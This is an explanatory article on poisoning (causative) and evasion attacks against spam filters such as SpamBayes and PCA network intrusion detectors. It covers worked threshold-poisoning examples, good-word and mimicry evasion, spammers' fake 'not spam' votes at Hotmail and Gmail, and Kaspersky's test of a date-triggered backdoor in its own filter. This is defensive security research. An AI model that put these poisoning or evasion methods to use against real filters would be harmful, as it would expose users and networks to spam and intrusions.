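# Causative attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors, and the assumption that data stay the same

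## What do spam filters and intrusion detectors assume about their data?

A spam filter separates unwanted email from legitimate email. An intrusion detector monitors network traffic, or the activity of a computer, for signs of an attack. Experts once wrote the rules for both by hand, but many systems now learn them from past data. Learning lets a system handle messages and intrusions that no expert foresaw. It also gives outsiders some influence over what the system learns, since anyone who can send an email or a packet may end up supplying part of the data.

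In a *causative attack*, the attacker uses that access to influence the training data and so change the resulting system. Most researchers now call this data poisoning. In *evasion*, the attacker leaves the training alone and disguises a malicious message or intrusion so that the trained system accepts it. Both break the assumption, shared by many learning methods, that future data will look like the training data.

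### Learning from examples

A classifier is a function f that takes a description of an item and returns a category. The description consists of features, which are measurable properties such as whether a message contains the word "invoice" or how much traffic crossed a cable in five minutes. Security work usually needs only two categories, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) labels malicious items 1 and benign items 0. A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the item's features and y is its correct label.

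To train a classifier, the designer picks a family of candidate functions and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y), which puts a number on how bad the answer f(x) is when the truth is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The learning algorithm looks for the candidate with the lowest average loss over the N training examples:

average training loss of f = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)]

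With the 0-or-1 loss, this average is the share of training examples that f gets wrong. The choice of f has to be restricted, though. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) that a lookup table storing the right answer for every training example fits those examples perfectly but gives no information about new cases. Designers therefore use simple functions, or add a penalty for complexity to the training loss, a technique called regularisation.

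Two systems from the 2000s illustrate this assumption. Both have published algorithms, and both were tested by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who did much of the early work on causative attacks.

SpamBayes is a free email filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reports more than 700,000 downloads. The program splits each email into tokens, which are roughly words, and counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones (*ham*) contain each token. A token's raw score is the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains it. If "refinance" appears in 8% of the spam and 2% of the ham, its raw score is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02), or 0.8. The program moves the scores of rare tokens towards a preset value, then combines the scores of the most informative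 tokens in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, according to Nelson and colleagues, a message that scores up to 0.15 is labelled ham, one above 0.9 is labelled spam, and anything in between is labelled "unsure".

Barreno and colleagues showed in 2010 that this counting can be read as loss minimisation, even though it doesn't appear to involve a search for a best function. The loss comes from a simple probability model for each token, and the pull towards the preset value is the penalty for complexity.

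The intrusion detector comes from *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) and was designed to spot unusual changes in traffic across a whole network. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a version for Abilene, an American research backbone. Each observation records the volume of traffic on each of 54 links during one stretch of time. Links share traffic, so their volumes tend to rise and fall together. If most of the traffic on one link also crosses the next, the two volumes plotted against each other lie close to a straight line, and a flood on only one of the links produces a point well away from it. With 54 links, the line becomes a flat surface of a few dimensions, which network researchers call the normal subspace. A standard technique, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the surface with the smallest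 average squared distance from the training observations, so it too minimises a loss. The detector raises an alarm when a new observation lies too far from the surface.

SpamBayes uses *supervised* learning, which means it needs labelled messages. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) describes a web page that lists recent messages with a ham or spam box already ticked according to the program's guess; the user corrects any mistakes and presses a button. The PCA detector uses no labels. It is an *anomaly detector*: it learns a model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, which is the general method that *Antidote*, by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), describes for intrusion detection by machine learning. Doing without labels saves a great deal of work on a busy network, but Huang and colleagues note that the method also assumes the training traffic contains nothing malicious,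 and whatever happens on the network during the training week helps to define what is normal.

### Why past error can stand in for future error

Call P_T the probability distribution that produces the training data, and P_E the distribution that produces the data the classifier meets in use (the E is for evaluation). Each covers items together with their true labels, so for email it fixes how much of the mail is spam, which words spam tends to contain and which words ham tends to contain. The *stationarity assumption* is

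P_T = P_E

The owner of a filter wants a low expected loss on future mail, that is, a low average of ℓ(f(x), y) over P_E. The owner cannot compute this during training, because the mail has not arrived yet, but can compute the average loss over the training set. If the training examples are independent draws from P_T, then for any fixed f this average approaches the expected loss under P_T as N grows. Under stationarity, P_T and P_E are the same distribution, so each candidate f has the same expected loss under both, and the candidate that does best on plenty of past data should do about best on future data too.

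Some gap remains because the algorithm chose f for its good performance on one particular sample. Designers usually test f on examples they held back from training. This test exposes the lookup table at once, but not a failure of stationarity, because the held-back examples come from the same past collection as the training examples.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a filter classifies all ham correctly but misses the 2% of spam that carries its text inside an image. Its overall error rate is 1%. If every spammer now switches to images, the filter misses all the spam and its error rate rises to 50%, although the filter and its training error of 1% are unchanged. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected losses of a fixed f under P_T and P_E differ by at most the *total variation distance* between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to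 any one event. In this example, that event is "spam with its text in an image". Its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.50, and the error rate rises by 49 percentage points, the most the bound allows. The increase is this large because the change is concentrated on messages the filter misses, which would rarely happen by chance but is what spammers have an incentive to bring about.

The argument also relies on the data being independent. Huang and colleagues treat independence as a separate assumption that both SpamBayes and the PCA detector make. An attacker who sends a coordinated batch of messages violates it.

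### What the mistakes cost

A *false positive* is a benign item that the classifier flags as malicious, such as a legitimate email sent to the spam folder or ordinary traffic that sets off an alarm. A *false negative* is a malicious item that the classifier labels as benign. An error rate counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it is a poor measure of a classifier when one kind does far more harm than the other.

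For email, false positives do more harm than false negatives. In *A Plan for Spam*, an essay whose ideas fed into SpamBayes, Graham (2002) judged that for most users losing a legitimate message is an order of magnitude worse than receiving spam. He added that the danger grows as filters improve, because people stop checking the mail that a good filter has caught. His filter doubled the count of each word in legitimate mail so that it would err towards letting spam through. A loss function that weights the two errors differently can have a similar effect, for example with a weight of 10 for a lost legitimate message and 1 for spam in the inbox.

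SpamBayes also makes the less harmful mistake, letting spam through, more often than it blocks legitimate mail (ham). In their 2010 experiments, Barreno and colleagues trained it on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, with no attacker present. The filter recognised 97% of the ham, marked 2.5% as unsure and sent practically none to the spam folder. It caught 80% of the spam, let 2.6% pass as ham and marked 18% as unsure. Nelson and colleagues regard too much unsure mail as almost as troublesome as errors, because the user has to read it anyway, and a filter that marks everything unsure saves no time.

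In intrusion detection, the more obvious danger is a false negative, an attack that nobody notices. In experiments that Huang and colleagues report, the PCA detector missed 3.67% of denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that overwhelm a target) before anyone had tampered with its training. False positives do more harm than they first appear to, because a detector makes so many judgements. One that examines a reading every five minutes makes 2,016 a week, so a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 20 false alarms a week on a network where nothing is wrong. If the system also blocks what it flags, each false alarm may cut off legitimate users. Barreno and colleagues imagine a dishonest merchant who wants this to happen to a competing web store's customers. In both fields, enough false positives eventually lead to false negatives, because people switch off a system that raises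 too many false alarms.

### Why the systems keep learning

SpamBayes' developers advise against training on old mail because, they say, a person's email changes over time, "sometimes subtly, sometimes dramatically". They recommend starting with 10 to 20 messages each of spam and legitimate mail, then training on the messages that the filter misclassifies or marks as unsure. Nelson and colleagues consider an organisation that pools everyone's incoming mail and retrains its filter periodically, for instance every week. Huang and colleagues likewise assume that the PCA detector's operators refit it each week to the previous week's traffic.

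In *periodic retraining*, the system learns a new function from a fresh batch of data at intervals. In *online learning*, it updates its function continually as data come in. SpamBayes comes close to this in its incremental mode, where it trains on a message as soon as the user drags it into the spam folder. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that online learning weakens the stationarity assumption enough to accommodate slow changes in the data. However, online learning still assumes that new data will resemble data from the recent past.

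There are good reasons to retrain despite the extra work. Legitimate mail changes when its owner takes a new job or develops a new interest. Ordinary network traffic also shifts gradually, which Huang and colleagues give as the reason many detectors need retraining. Attackers, meanwhile, change their methods on purpose. Handwritten detection rules often fail against new kinds of intrusion, which is a large part of why researchers turned to machine learning, and a learned model will fail in much the same way if nobody updates it.

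*Concept drift* is any change over time in P_t, the distribution that a classifier faces at time t. The mix of categories can change, as when a spam campaign doubles the share of spam in the mail. The contents of a category can change, as when spammers move from selling watches to selling loans. The correct label for the same item can also change, as when someone signs up for a newsletter and a year later considers it spam. The term covers changes that nobody intends, such as a seasonal rise in traffic, as well as changes that an attacker causes deliberately.

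Graham expected word-counting filters to evolve along with the spam. He gave the example of spammers who disguise a word by replacing a letter with a digit. Once the filter has trained on a few such messages, it treats the odd spelling as stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary spelling. This is a persuasive argument about evasion, at least for spelling tricks. But Graham was asking how well a spammer who knew the method could get a message past the filter. A spammer might also write a message to influence what the filter learns, and frequent retraining does not protect against that.

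If the system never retrains, P_E moves away from P_T, and attackers can speed this up. Retraining on recent data brings the two back together, but attackers wrote some of that data. Barreno and colleagues argued in 2010 that attackers can easily break the stationarity assumption once they control some of the data, either in training or in use. They called analysing and strengthening learning methods under those conditions "the crux of the secure learning problem".

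## How do causative attacks differ from evasion?

An attacker can break the stationarity assumption by changing the data a system trains on (a causative attack) or the data it encounters after training (evasion). In 2010 Barreno and colleagues expressed the difference as two games, each between a defender, who chooses how the system learns, and an attacker, who chooses data.

### The two games

The *exploratory game* covers attacks that leave training alone and exploit errors the trained classifier already makes. Evasion is the commonest of them. The game goes like this:

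1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing the data that the classifier will meet in use.
3. The defender draws a training set X from P_T, over which the attacker has no influence, and trains the classifier f = H(X).
4. The attacker applies A_E, which may depend on both X and f. The result is the distribution P_E.
5. The classifier labels a set of examples from P_E. Each example adds a cost C(x, f(x), y), which depends on the item, the classifier's answer and the true label.

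In the *causative game*, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T at step 2, and A_T determines P_T before training. The other steps stay the same.

An evader can study the finished classifier and tailor a message to it. A causative attacker acts before the classifier exists, and so has to predict what the learning algorithm will produce from the poisoned data. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and often something about the training data too. When the classifier is retrained repeatedly, for example every week, the attacker and defender both know what happened in earlier rounds, so the attacker can use last week's classifier to design this week's poisoned data.

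Let P be the distribution of the data when nobody interferes. An evader leaves the training distribution P_T equal to P and changes the evaluation distribution P_E. A causative attacker changes P_T and sometimes cannot change P_E. Huang and colleagues give the example of an attack meant to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. Other people write that mail, so the attacker can only change the training data. In both kinds of attack, P_T and P_E differ.

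When the attacker adds messages to a training set, P_T becomes a mixture:

P_T = (1 − α)P + αQ

Q is the distribution the attacker chose, and α is the *contamination fraction*, the share of the training set the attacker wrote. If α is 0.05, one training message in 20 comes from Q. The total variation distance between P_T and P is then at most 0.05, but this does not guarantee that the harm is small, because the bound based on this distance applies to a fixed f, and training on poisoned data produces a different f.

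The formula fits what Huang and colleagues call an insertion model, in which the attacker adds a limited number of examples and can design each one freely. It fits network traffic less well, because each observation combines the traffic of many users. An attacker can change many observations slightly but cannot fully control any of them. Huang and colleagues call this an alteration model and measure the attack by the size of the changes.

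### A filter with one threshold

A simple spam filter might score every message by a fixed rule, giving higher scores to messages that look more like spam. It learns only a threshold, which it sets midway between the average score of the legitimate messages and the average score of the spam in its training set. If it trains on 100 legitimate messages with an average score of 2 and 100 spam messages with an average score of 8, the threshold is 5, and the filter blocks any message that scores higher.

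A spammer who wants to evade this filter rewrites one message until its score drops to 4.9, just below the threshold of 5, and the message gets through. The threshold doesn't change, so the filter treats all other mail as before.

Now suppose an attacker gets 50 extra messages into the training set, each with a score of 0 and a spam label. The contamination fraction is 50/250, or 20%. The average for spam falls to (100 × 8 + 50 × 0)/150 = 5.33, and the threshold falls to (2 + 5.33)/2 = 3.67. The filter now blocks legitimate mail that scores between 3.67 and 5, although its senders have changed nothing. It also blocks the evader's message, which scores 4.9.

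Another attacker might instead add 25 messages that score 10 and are labeled ham, which makes α about 11%. The average for ham rises to (100 × 2 + 25 × 10)/125 = 3.6, and the threshold rises to 5.8. All spam that scores between 5 and 5.8 now gets through, including spam from senders who had no part in the attack.

Real filters have more to corrupt than this one: poisoning SpamBayes can change the scores of the words themselves.

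### Eight kinds of attack

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three axes. *Influence* separates causative attacks from exploratory ones. *Security violation* separates *integrity attacks*, which let malicious items through as false negatives, from *availability attacks*, which make the system unusable, usually by blocking legitimate items as false positives. *Specificity* separates *targeted* attacks, which concern one item or a few, from *indiscriminate* attacks, which concern a broad class of them. Influence determines the attacker's moves in the game. The other two axes determine the cost function C, which might, for example, assign high costs to false negatives alone, or to a single message.

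Two options on each of three axes make eight classes. The email examples below largely follow those of Barreno and colleagues.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Send harmless mail made from the words of one planned spam message, so that the retrained filter accepts it | Send spam containing the words of one expected message, such as a customer's order, so that the retrained filter blocks the order |
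| Causative, indiscriminate | Do the same for a campaign with many variants, when it is enough for any variant to get through | Send spam containing much of a dictionary, so that the retrained filter blocks legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies flood that inbox |
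| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try out disguises on several campaigns and use whichever gets through | Flood inboxes across a whole organisation with such replies |

Barreno and colleagues illustrate a causative attack with a sales pitch for watches: "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The harmless sentence "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" uses the same words, so a filter that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart. If the filter trains on enough harmless versions labeled as ham (legitimate email), it will accept the pitch. The attack works less well for words such as "Viagra", which are already strong evidence of spam, and it fails if the campaign starts before the filter retrains.

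The exploratory availability examples are the weakest in the table. A flood of bounced messages is a nuisance, but the filter correctly lets them through because they are not spam. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on learning components. They suspected that someone who wants to cause a denial of service, and cannot influence training, will find easier ways to do it. They did suggest one attack that exploits the filter itself, in which a spammer could delay the mail by sending many images to a filter that processes them slowly.

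### Good words and mimicry

In a *good word attack*, a spammer adds words that a filter associates with legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) tested this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Both filters add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the total with a threshold. Words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam have negative weights, so a spammer can append them until the total falls below the threshold.

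A spammer has to choose the words carefully. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because a lot of spam at the time already contained them. Very common English words helped, but a spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get a typical blocked message through. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the best source of such words for each filter, 112 were enough against a naive Bayes filter, which treats words as independent evidence, and 149 against a maximum entropy filter, which fits all the weights together.

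None of this required feedback from the filter, but a spammer with an account behind the same filter can do better by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek's method starts from a legitimate message and changes it into spam one word at a time until the filter classifies it as spam. The message is then so close to the threshold that adding a single word shows whether that word is good. About 3,100 test messages reduced the number of words to 59 for naive Bayes, and about 4,300 reduced it to 20 for maximum entropy. With more than 60,000 test messages, the numbers fell to 29 and 9. The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two without an attack, but it gave some words very large negative weights, which made it easier to fool once a spammer had found those words.

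The equivalent in intrusion detection is a *mimicry attack*, in which an intruder imitates normal behaviour. Barreno and colleagues describe one that Tan and colleagues devised in 2002 against a detector called stide. Stide compares short sequences of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, with sequences from normal use. Tan and colleagues rewrote two intrusions so that every sequence short enough for stide to examine also occurred in normal use. In 2006, Fogla and Lee encrypted a network attack so that its statistics matched those of ordinary traffic. In both cases, the intruder fits the attack to the detector's model of normal behaviour without changing the model.

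### Timing, access and who suffers

Evasion takes effect as soon as the message arrives. A causative attack takes effect only after the next retraining, and may fail if the defender discards the data or retrains too late. If it succeeds, the effect lasts as long as the poisoned data influence the classifier. In the threshold example, removing the 25 poisoned messages and retraining returns the threshold to 5. Evasion leaves no poisoned data to remove, but the spammer can reuse the same trick until the filter changes.

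An evading message harms whoever receives it, while a poisoned classifier harms everyone whose data pass through it, whether that is one person with a personal filter or all the customers of a large email provider. Poisoning for integrity also helps other attackers, as the threshold at 5.8 does.

Evasion needs less access than a causative attack, because anyone who can send a message can attempt it, while a causative attacker must also get examples into the training set with useful labels. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick a user into labelling spam as ham, but more plausible that a user would label as spam a scrambled legitimate message with some spam-like additions. By that reasoning, the 50 spam-labelled messages in the example are easier to arrange than the 25 ham-labelled ones. But a causative attacker has more freedom over content, because a poisoned example only has to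 affect training, while spam that evades a filter must still sell something and a disguised intrusion must still work.

Whether evasion or a causative attack is easier to notice depends on the case. Readers easily notice spam in their inbox, but a successful mimicry attack may leave no sign. Extensive probing can give an evader away, since tens of thousands of test messages look odd. Poisoned training data can be harder to spot, and Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual causative attacks on a system that learns continually may be difficult to detect. Held-back test examples are of limited help if they are poisoned too. Users may also miss some of the damage because, as Huang and colleagues point out, they are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder than spam in the inbox.

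### Probing without poisoning

The word "exploratory" is misleading, because causative attackers explore too. An attacker who wants to poison SpamBayes must search for the most damaging messages, and may send test messages to learn how the filter scores them. The attack is still causative if the defender trains on the resulting messages. Barreno and colleagues added to the confusion in 2006 by describing exploratory attacks as ways to discover information about the learner. Their 2010 definition distinguishes the two types by whether the attack affects training.

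Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, studied probing on its own. Their attacker starts with one message that the classifier accepts and one that it blocks, and can check how the classifier labels any other message. The attacker wants to find a message that the classifier accepts and that differs as little as possible from the intended spam. For a classifier that adds up word weights, as the Hotmail filters do, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can find a message needing at most twice the minimum number of changes, where each word added or removed counts as one change. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of words. The proof assumes that the classifier stays fixed during the queries. If a real filter retrained on those test messages, the probing would have a causative effect, even if the attacker did not intend one.

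The term "dictionary attack" is also ambiguous. Lowd and Meek used it for adding random dictionary words to spam to try to evade a filter. Nelson and colleagues later used it for spam full of dictionary words that corrupts a filter during training. Messages from the two attacks could look identical, and the attacks would then differ only in whether the defender trains the filter on the message or just classifies it.

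In 2006, Barreno and colleagues distinguished an *attack*, which targets a learning system, from an *intrusion*, which targets the computers that the system protects. Poisoned traffic can therefore be an attack without being an intrusion.

### When evading messages become training data

When a filter is retrained regularly, a message that evades it this week may become a training example next week. In the repeated game, the message is evaluation data in one round and training data in the next, where its effect on the filter depends on its label.

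A spammer whose messages score 4.9 gets past a filter with a threshold of 5. If the recipient marks seven of these messages as spam and the filter retrains, the threshold drops just below 4.9. The filter then blocks the eighth message, but it also blocks legitimate mail that scores between 4.9 and 5. If the filter instead retrained on its own labels, it would count the seven messages as ham, the threshold would rise to 5.09, and more spam would get through.

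Lowd and Meek tested retraining with correctly labeled data. Their good word attacks had reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 messages that included the disguised spam, the amount blocked under attack returned to within 1.4% of its original level. The result is encouraging, but they called the experiment preliminary. They repeated the new messages in the training set to give them extra weight, and chose the number of repeats that gave the best results on the test data. They also assumed that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

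Retraining on disguised spam can make a filter block legitimate mail, because the good words in that spam also appear in honest messages. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests of spam padded with common words. The filter's precision (the share of flagged messages that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other, because the filter was flagging too many messages. Lowd and Meek compared their filters at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, so this kind of damage should have reduced the amount of spam blocked, but they found almost no reduction. Retraining on evasive spam evidently can do harm, but doesn't always. A spammer may cause this harm by accident while only trying to reach the inbox, or on purpose if they understand retraining.

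### The terms in use today

Biggio and Roli noted in *Wild Patterns* (2018) that most researchers had come to say "poisoning" and "evasion" where earlier work said "causative" and "exploratory". The old and new terms match only loosely. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide attacks by the stage at which they happen, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment.

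Their *data poisoning* corresponds to a causative attack. Their broader category of poisoning also includes *model poisoning*, in which the attacker changes the classifier's internal numbers directly, possibly without touching the training data. They have no single term for exploratory attacks, which include both evasion and privacy attacks. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. Huang and colleagues had already added privacy violations to the older scheme in 2011.

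Vassilev and colleagues keep the terms "integrity" and "availability" for the attacker's aims. They place evasion under integrity and *energy-latency attacks*, which require only the ability to query a deployed model, under availability. Biggio and Roli's 2018 table left the cell for availability attacks on test data empty, but the slow-image trick that Barreno and colleagues imagined in 2010 would fit there.

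The new taxonomy makes finer distinctions about specificity. *Targeted poisoning* aims at a few chosen items, much as before. *Backdoor poisoning* teaches the classifier to respond to a particular pattern, such as an unusual phrase, which the attacker later adds to any item that should be misclassified. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The causative game of 2010 can represent them because its attacker chooses both A_T and A_E. The new taxonomy also separates attackers who control the labels of their training examples from those who do not, and calls the second kind of attack *clean-label* poisoning.

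### Are causative attacks worse?

Barreno and colleagues found causative attacks more compelling to study than evasion because they are "unique to machine learning systems and potentially more harmful". Both claims need some qualification.

Causative attacks are unique to learning systems only if "learning" covers every system that updates itself from what it observes. A filter with rules fixed in advance by an expert has no training data to corrupt, though a spammer can still disguise words to get past it. But some systems change in response to what outsiders send even when their classifier stays the same. Barreno and colleagues mention an intrusion prevention system that blocks any computer from which an intrusion seems to come, so an attacker can forge intrusions from an innocent computer to get it blocked. They class this attack as exploratory, presumably because the classifier itself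 does not change, yet the attacker's input changes how the system treats the innocent computer's later traffic. A simple handwritten blocking rule would have the same weakness.

Causative attacks may do more harm than evasion because one successful poisoning can affect mail or traffic that the attacker never sees, and an availability attack may lead users to switch the filter off. But evasion needs no access to training, and in Lowd and Meek's experiments the best word lists got nearly all blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. Barreno and colleagues observed that the known attacks by spammers on filters in use tended to be exploratory integrity attacks. They measured only causative attacks in their SpamBayes experiments, so their results don't show which kind does more damage for the same effort. They claim only that causative attacks are potentially more harmful, and the wider harm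 depends on getting poisoned examples into the training set.

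## Can attackers get their data into training, and have they done so?

Poisoning works only if the victim trains on something the attacker wrote. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can send email that the victim will use for training, which they called the *contamination assumption*. They limited this assumption in two ways. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but can't freely choose its headers (the lines that record the sender, the date, the mail program and so on), and the victim always trains on the attacker's messages as spam.

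The limit on labels matters more, because spam-labelled messages can make a filter block legitimate mail but do little to help spam get through. Nelson and colleagues noted that ham-labelled messages could put spam in the inbox, but chose to show how much damage an attacker could do without them. The best-documented attacks on real filters, however, depend on ham labels.

### Routes into an email filter

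If a filter retrains on all incoming mail, everything the attacker sends goes into the training set. Nobody has time to label every message, so most keep the label the filter gave them, and users correct a few. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, described how this could lead to mislabeled training data at Google even without an attack. Users reported only the filter's mistakes, and many never reported anything. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, most copies could enter the training set as legitimate mail. An attacker can't choose the label a message gets this way but can often predict it, since a message full of blatant advertising will almost certainly be labeled spam.

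When the user labels the training set by hand, the attacker's messages enter it as spam unless they fool the user into labeling them ham. The attacker also can't control whether the user trains on a message or just deletes it.

A filter that retrains only on its mistakes is harder to attack. The attacker's message has to get past the current filter, so that the user corrects the label to spam, and then damage the filter when used for training. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might manage both. Such an attack would tend to limit itself, though, because once the filter classifies the messages as spam, further copies are no longer mistakes and the filter stops training on them.

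Large email providers also learn from the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Anyone can open an account and press these buttons, so an attacker can label spam as ham without tricking another user into doing it. But the attacker can't control how honest users vote on the same messages, or how much weight the provider gives each account.

Attackers also have more control over some headers than others. The sender's software writes many of them, so an attacker can imitate another company's mail program. But the receiving server itself records which computer delivered the message, and authentication schemes let it check whether the message came from the domain it names. Nelson and colleagues cautiously gave their attack messages either empty headers or headers copied whole from a random spam message.

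### Routes into a network detector

Network detectors seldom have anyone to label their data. An anomaly detector such as the PCA detector treats its training traffic as normal, so anything an attacker sends during the training period is automatically labeled "normal". That label helps an intruder who wants a later attack to pass unnoticed. In email, by contrast, the easy label for an attacker to get is spam.

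The attacker can't control everyone else's traffic and may not know which days the operators will train on. If the attacker's extra traffic is too conspicuous, it may set off the existing detector, and the operators can then leave those days out of the training data.

Other systems learn what attacks look like. They collect traffic from computers they presume to be infected, then search for patterns that are common there and rare in ordinary traffic. They label everything a suspect computer sends as malicious, so an attacker who controls one can mix harmless patterns into its traffic, and the system may learn to treat those patterns as signs of an attack. The attacker cannot use this method to get traffic labeled "normal", and controlling the infected computer gives no influence over the ordinary traffic the system uses for comparison.

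### Spammers who vote "not spam"

In June 2010, Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers for manipulating the spam filter of Hotmail, its free email service. According to the company's account in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. According to the complaint, as reported in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the defendants moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it.

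*Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reports that ready-made accounts cost as little as $15 per thousand, according to the complaint. At that price, a million would have cost about $15,000.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, though Microsoft had little reason to invent a story in which spammers fooled its own staff. They are also the clearest public claim that an attack of this kind worked. The false votes may have changed what the filter learned, but the complaint, as MediaPost reports it, describes how they misled people at Microsoft, who made the final decision.

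Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found the same tactic in four months of voting data from a large web mail provider. Spammers had taken over ordinary people's accounts and used bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes made the spam look legitimate, so the computers that sent it could keep sending for longer. The researchers developed a method of grouping accounts that identified 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

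Votes like these are a causative attack even if they never reach a word-counting classifier. Taylor and colleagues explain that Google kept a running count of spam and legitimate mail from each sender, based partly on clicks of the two buttons, and used it to score the sender's reputation. They call this a simple form of online learning, so a false vote is a training example with a false label.

Gmail has faced the same problem more recently. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups mark huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw the filter off. It counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein had access to Google's data, so this is good evidence that spammers tried. But he didn't say how many accounts or reports were involved, or whether more spam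 reached inboxes afterwards, so we can't tell whether the attempts succeeded. Google may have noticed these four because they were large and clumsy, or because its monitoring was good enough to catch most attempts.

He also described attackers who file false complaints against legitimate content, for example to harm a competitor or take revenge. If a system learns from those complaints, filing them is an availability attack in which the attacker again sets the label.

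### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the security company tried to poison part of its own anti-spam system to find weaknesses and test defences. The target was DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious email until the rest of the system has updated its rules and can scan the message again. DeepQuarantine looks only at headers. Its training labels are the anti-spam engine's verdicts on mail sent to customers who have agreed to share data, so an outsider can affect the labels by sending mail.

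The researchers imagined an attacker who wants the network to quarantine all email from a rival company. They made examples with headers that imitated the company's, labelled them as spam, and added them to both the training data and the test data in shares from 0.1% to 10%. They retrained the network and checked how it classified the company's real mail. In the earlier taxonomy, this is a targeted availability attack. It uses only spam labels, as Nelson and colleagues assumed, but it requires control over headers, which they ruled out.

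Once the fakes exceeded about 5% of the data, the network was very likely to quarantine the company's mail. Yet its precision and recall (the share of spam it caught) hardly changed on the test data. One likely reason is that the test data contained fakes with the same false labels, so predicting those labels counted as correct.

With 100 million training messages, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million to reach 5%, which the researchers thought their monitoring would probably detect. They then tried a backdoor tied to a particular date, which needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 of the 100 million messages. When they set the date a year ahead, their tests before release showed no sign of the attack.

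The researchers put the fakes straight into their samples, so the experiment shows what DeepQuarantine would learn from poisoned data, but not that an outsider could get the data in. Securelist warns that a poisoned model could cut off a company's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers, but the damage may be smaller than that. Securelist also explains that the system delivers a quarantined message if the second scan finds nothing wrong, so most of the company's mail would only be delayed.

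### How common is poisoning in practice?

No public survey or incident record from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how often attackers poison deployed spam filters or intrusion detectors with how often they evade them. The available figures cover machine learning in general and vary widely.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and what happened. Five described something that the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning: three cases of evasion and two of poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted were intentional. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, employees of a partner firm who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged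 the work. None of the five respondents described an attack on a spam filter or an intrusion detector.

One respondent mentioned a security model that performed worse after retraining because a single family of malware had become too common in the data. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter, although the problem looked like poisoning.

Much higher figures have appeared since. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 security managers in the United States and the United Kingdom worked for organisations that had been victims of data poisoning. A company that sells a compliance platform commissioned the survey, and it is unclear from the headline figure what the managers counted as poisoning or which systems were affected. Given how few cases Grosse and colleagues found when they asked for descriptions, the figure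 is weak evidence of how often poisoning happens. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 security leaders, and 32% reported attacks on AI applications through the prompt, the text that a user gives a generative model. Those attacks target a model in use, and the survey was not about spam filters or intrusion detectors.

Bursztein's account, from inside one company, allows a rough comparison of evasion and poisoning. He wrote that adversaries "constantly" probe classifiers, and described a black market in services that test malicious files against antivirus software and disguise them. His evidence for poisoning was a handful of large campaigns over a few months. Evasion seems much more common, as one would expect if it needs less access.

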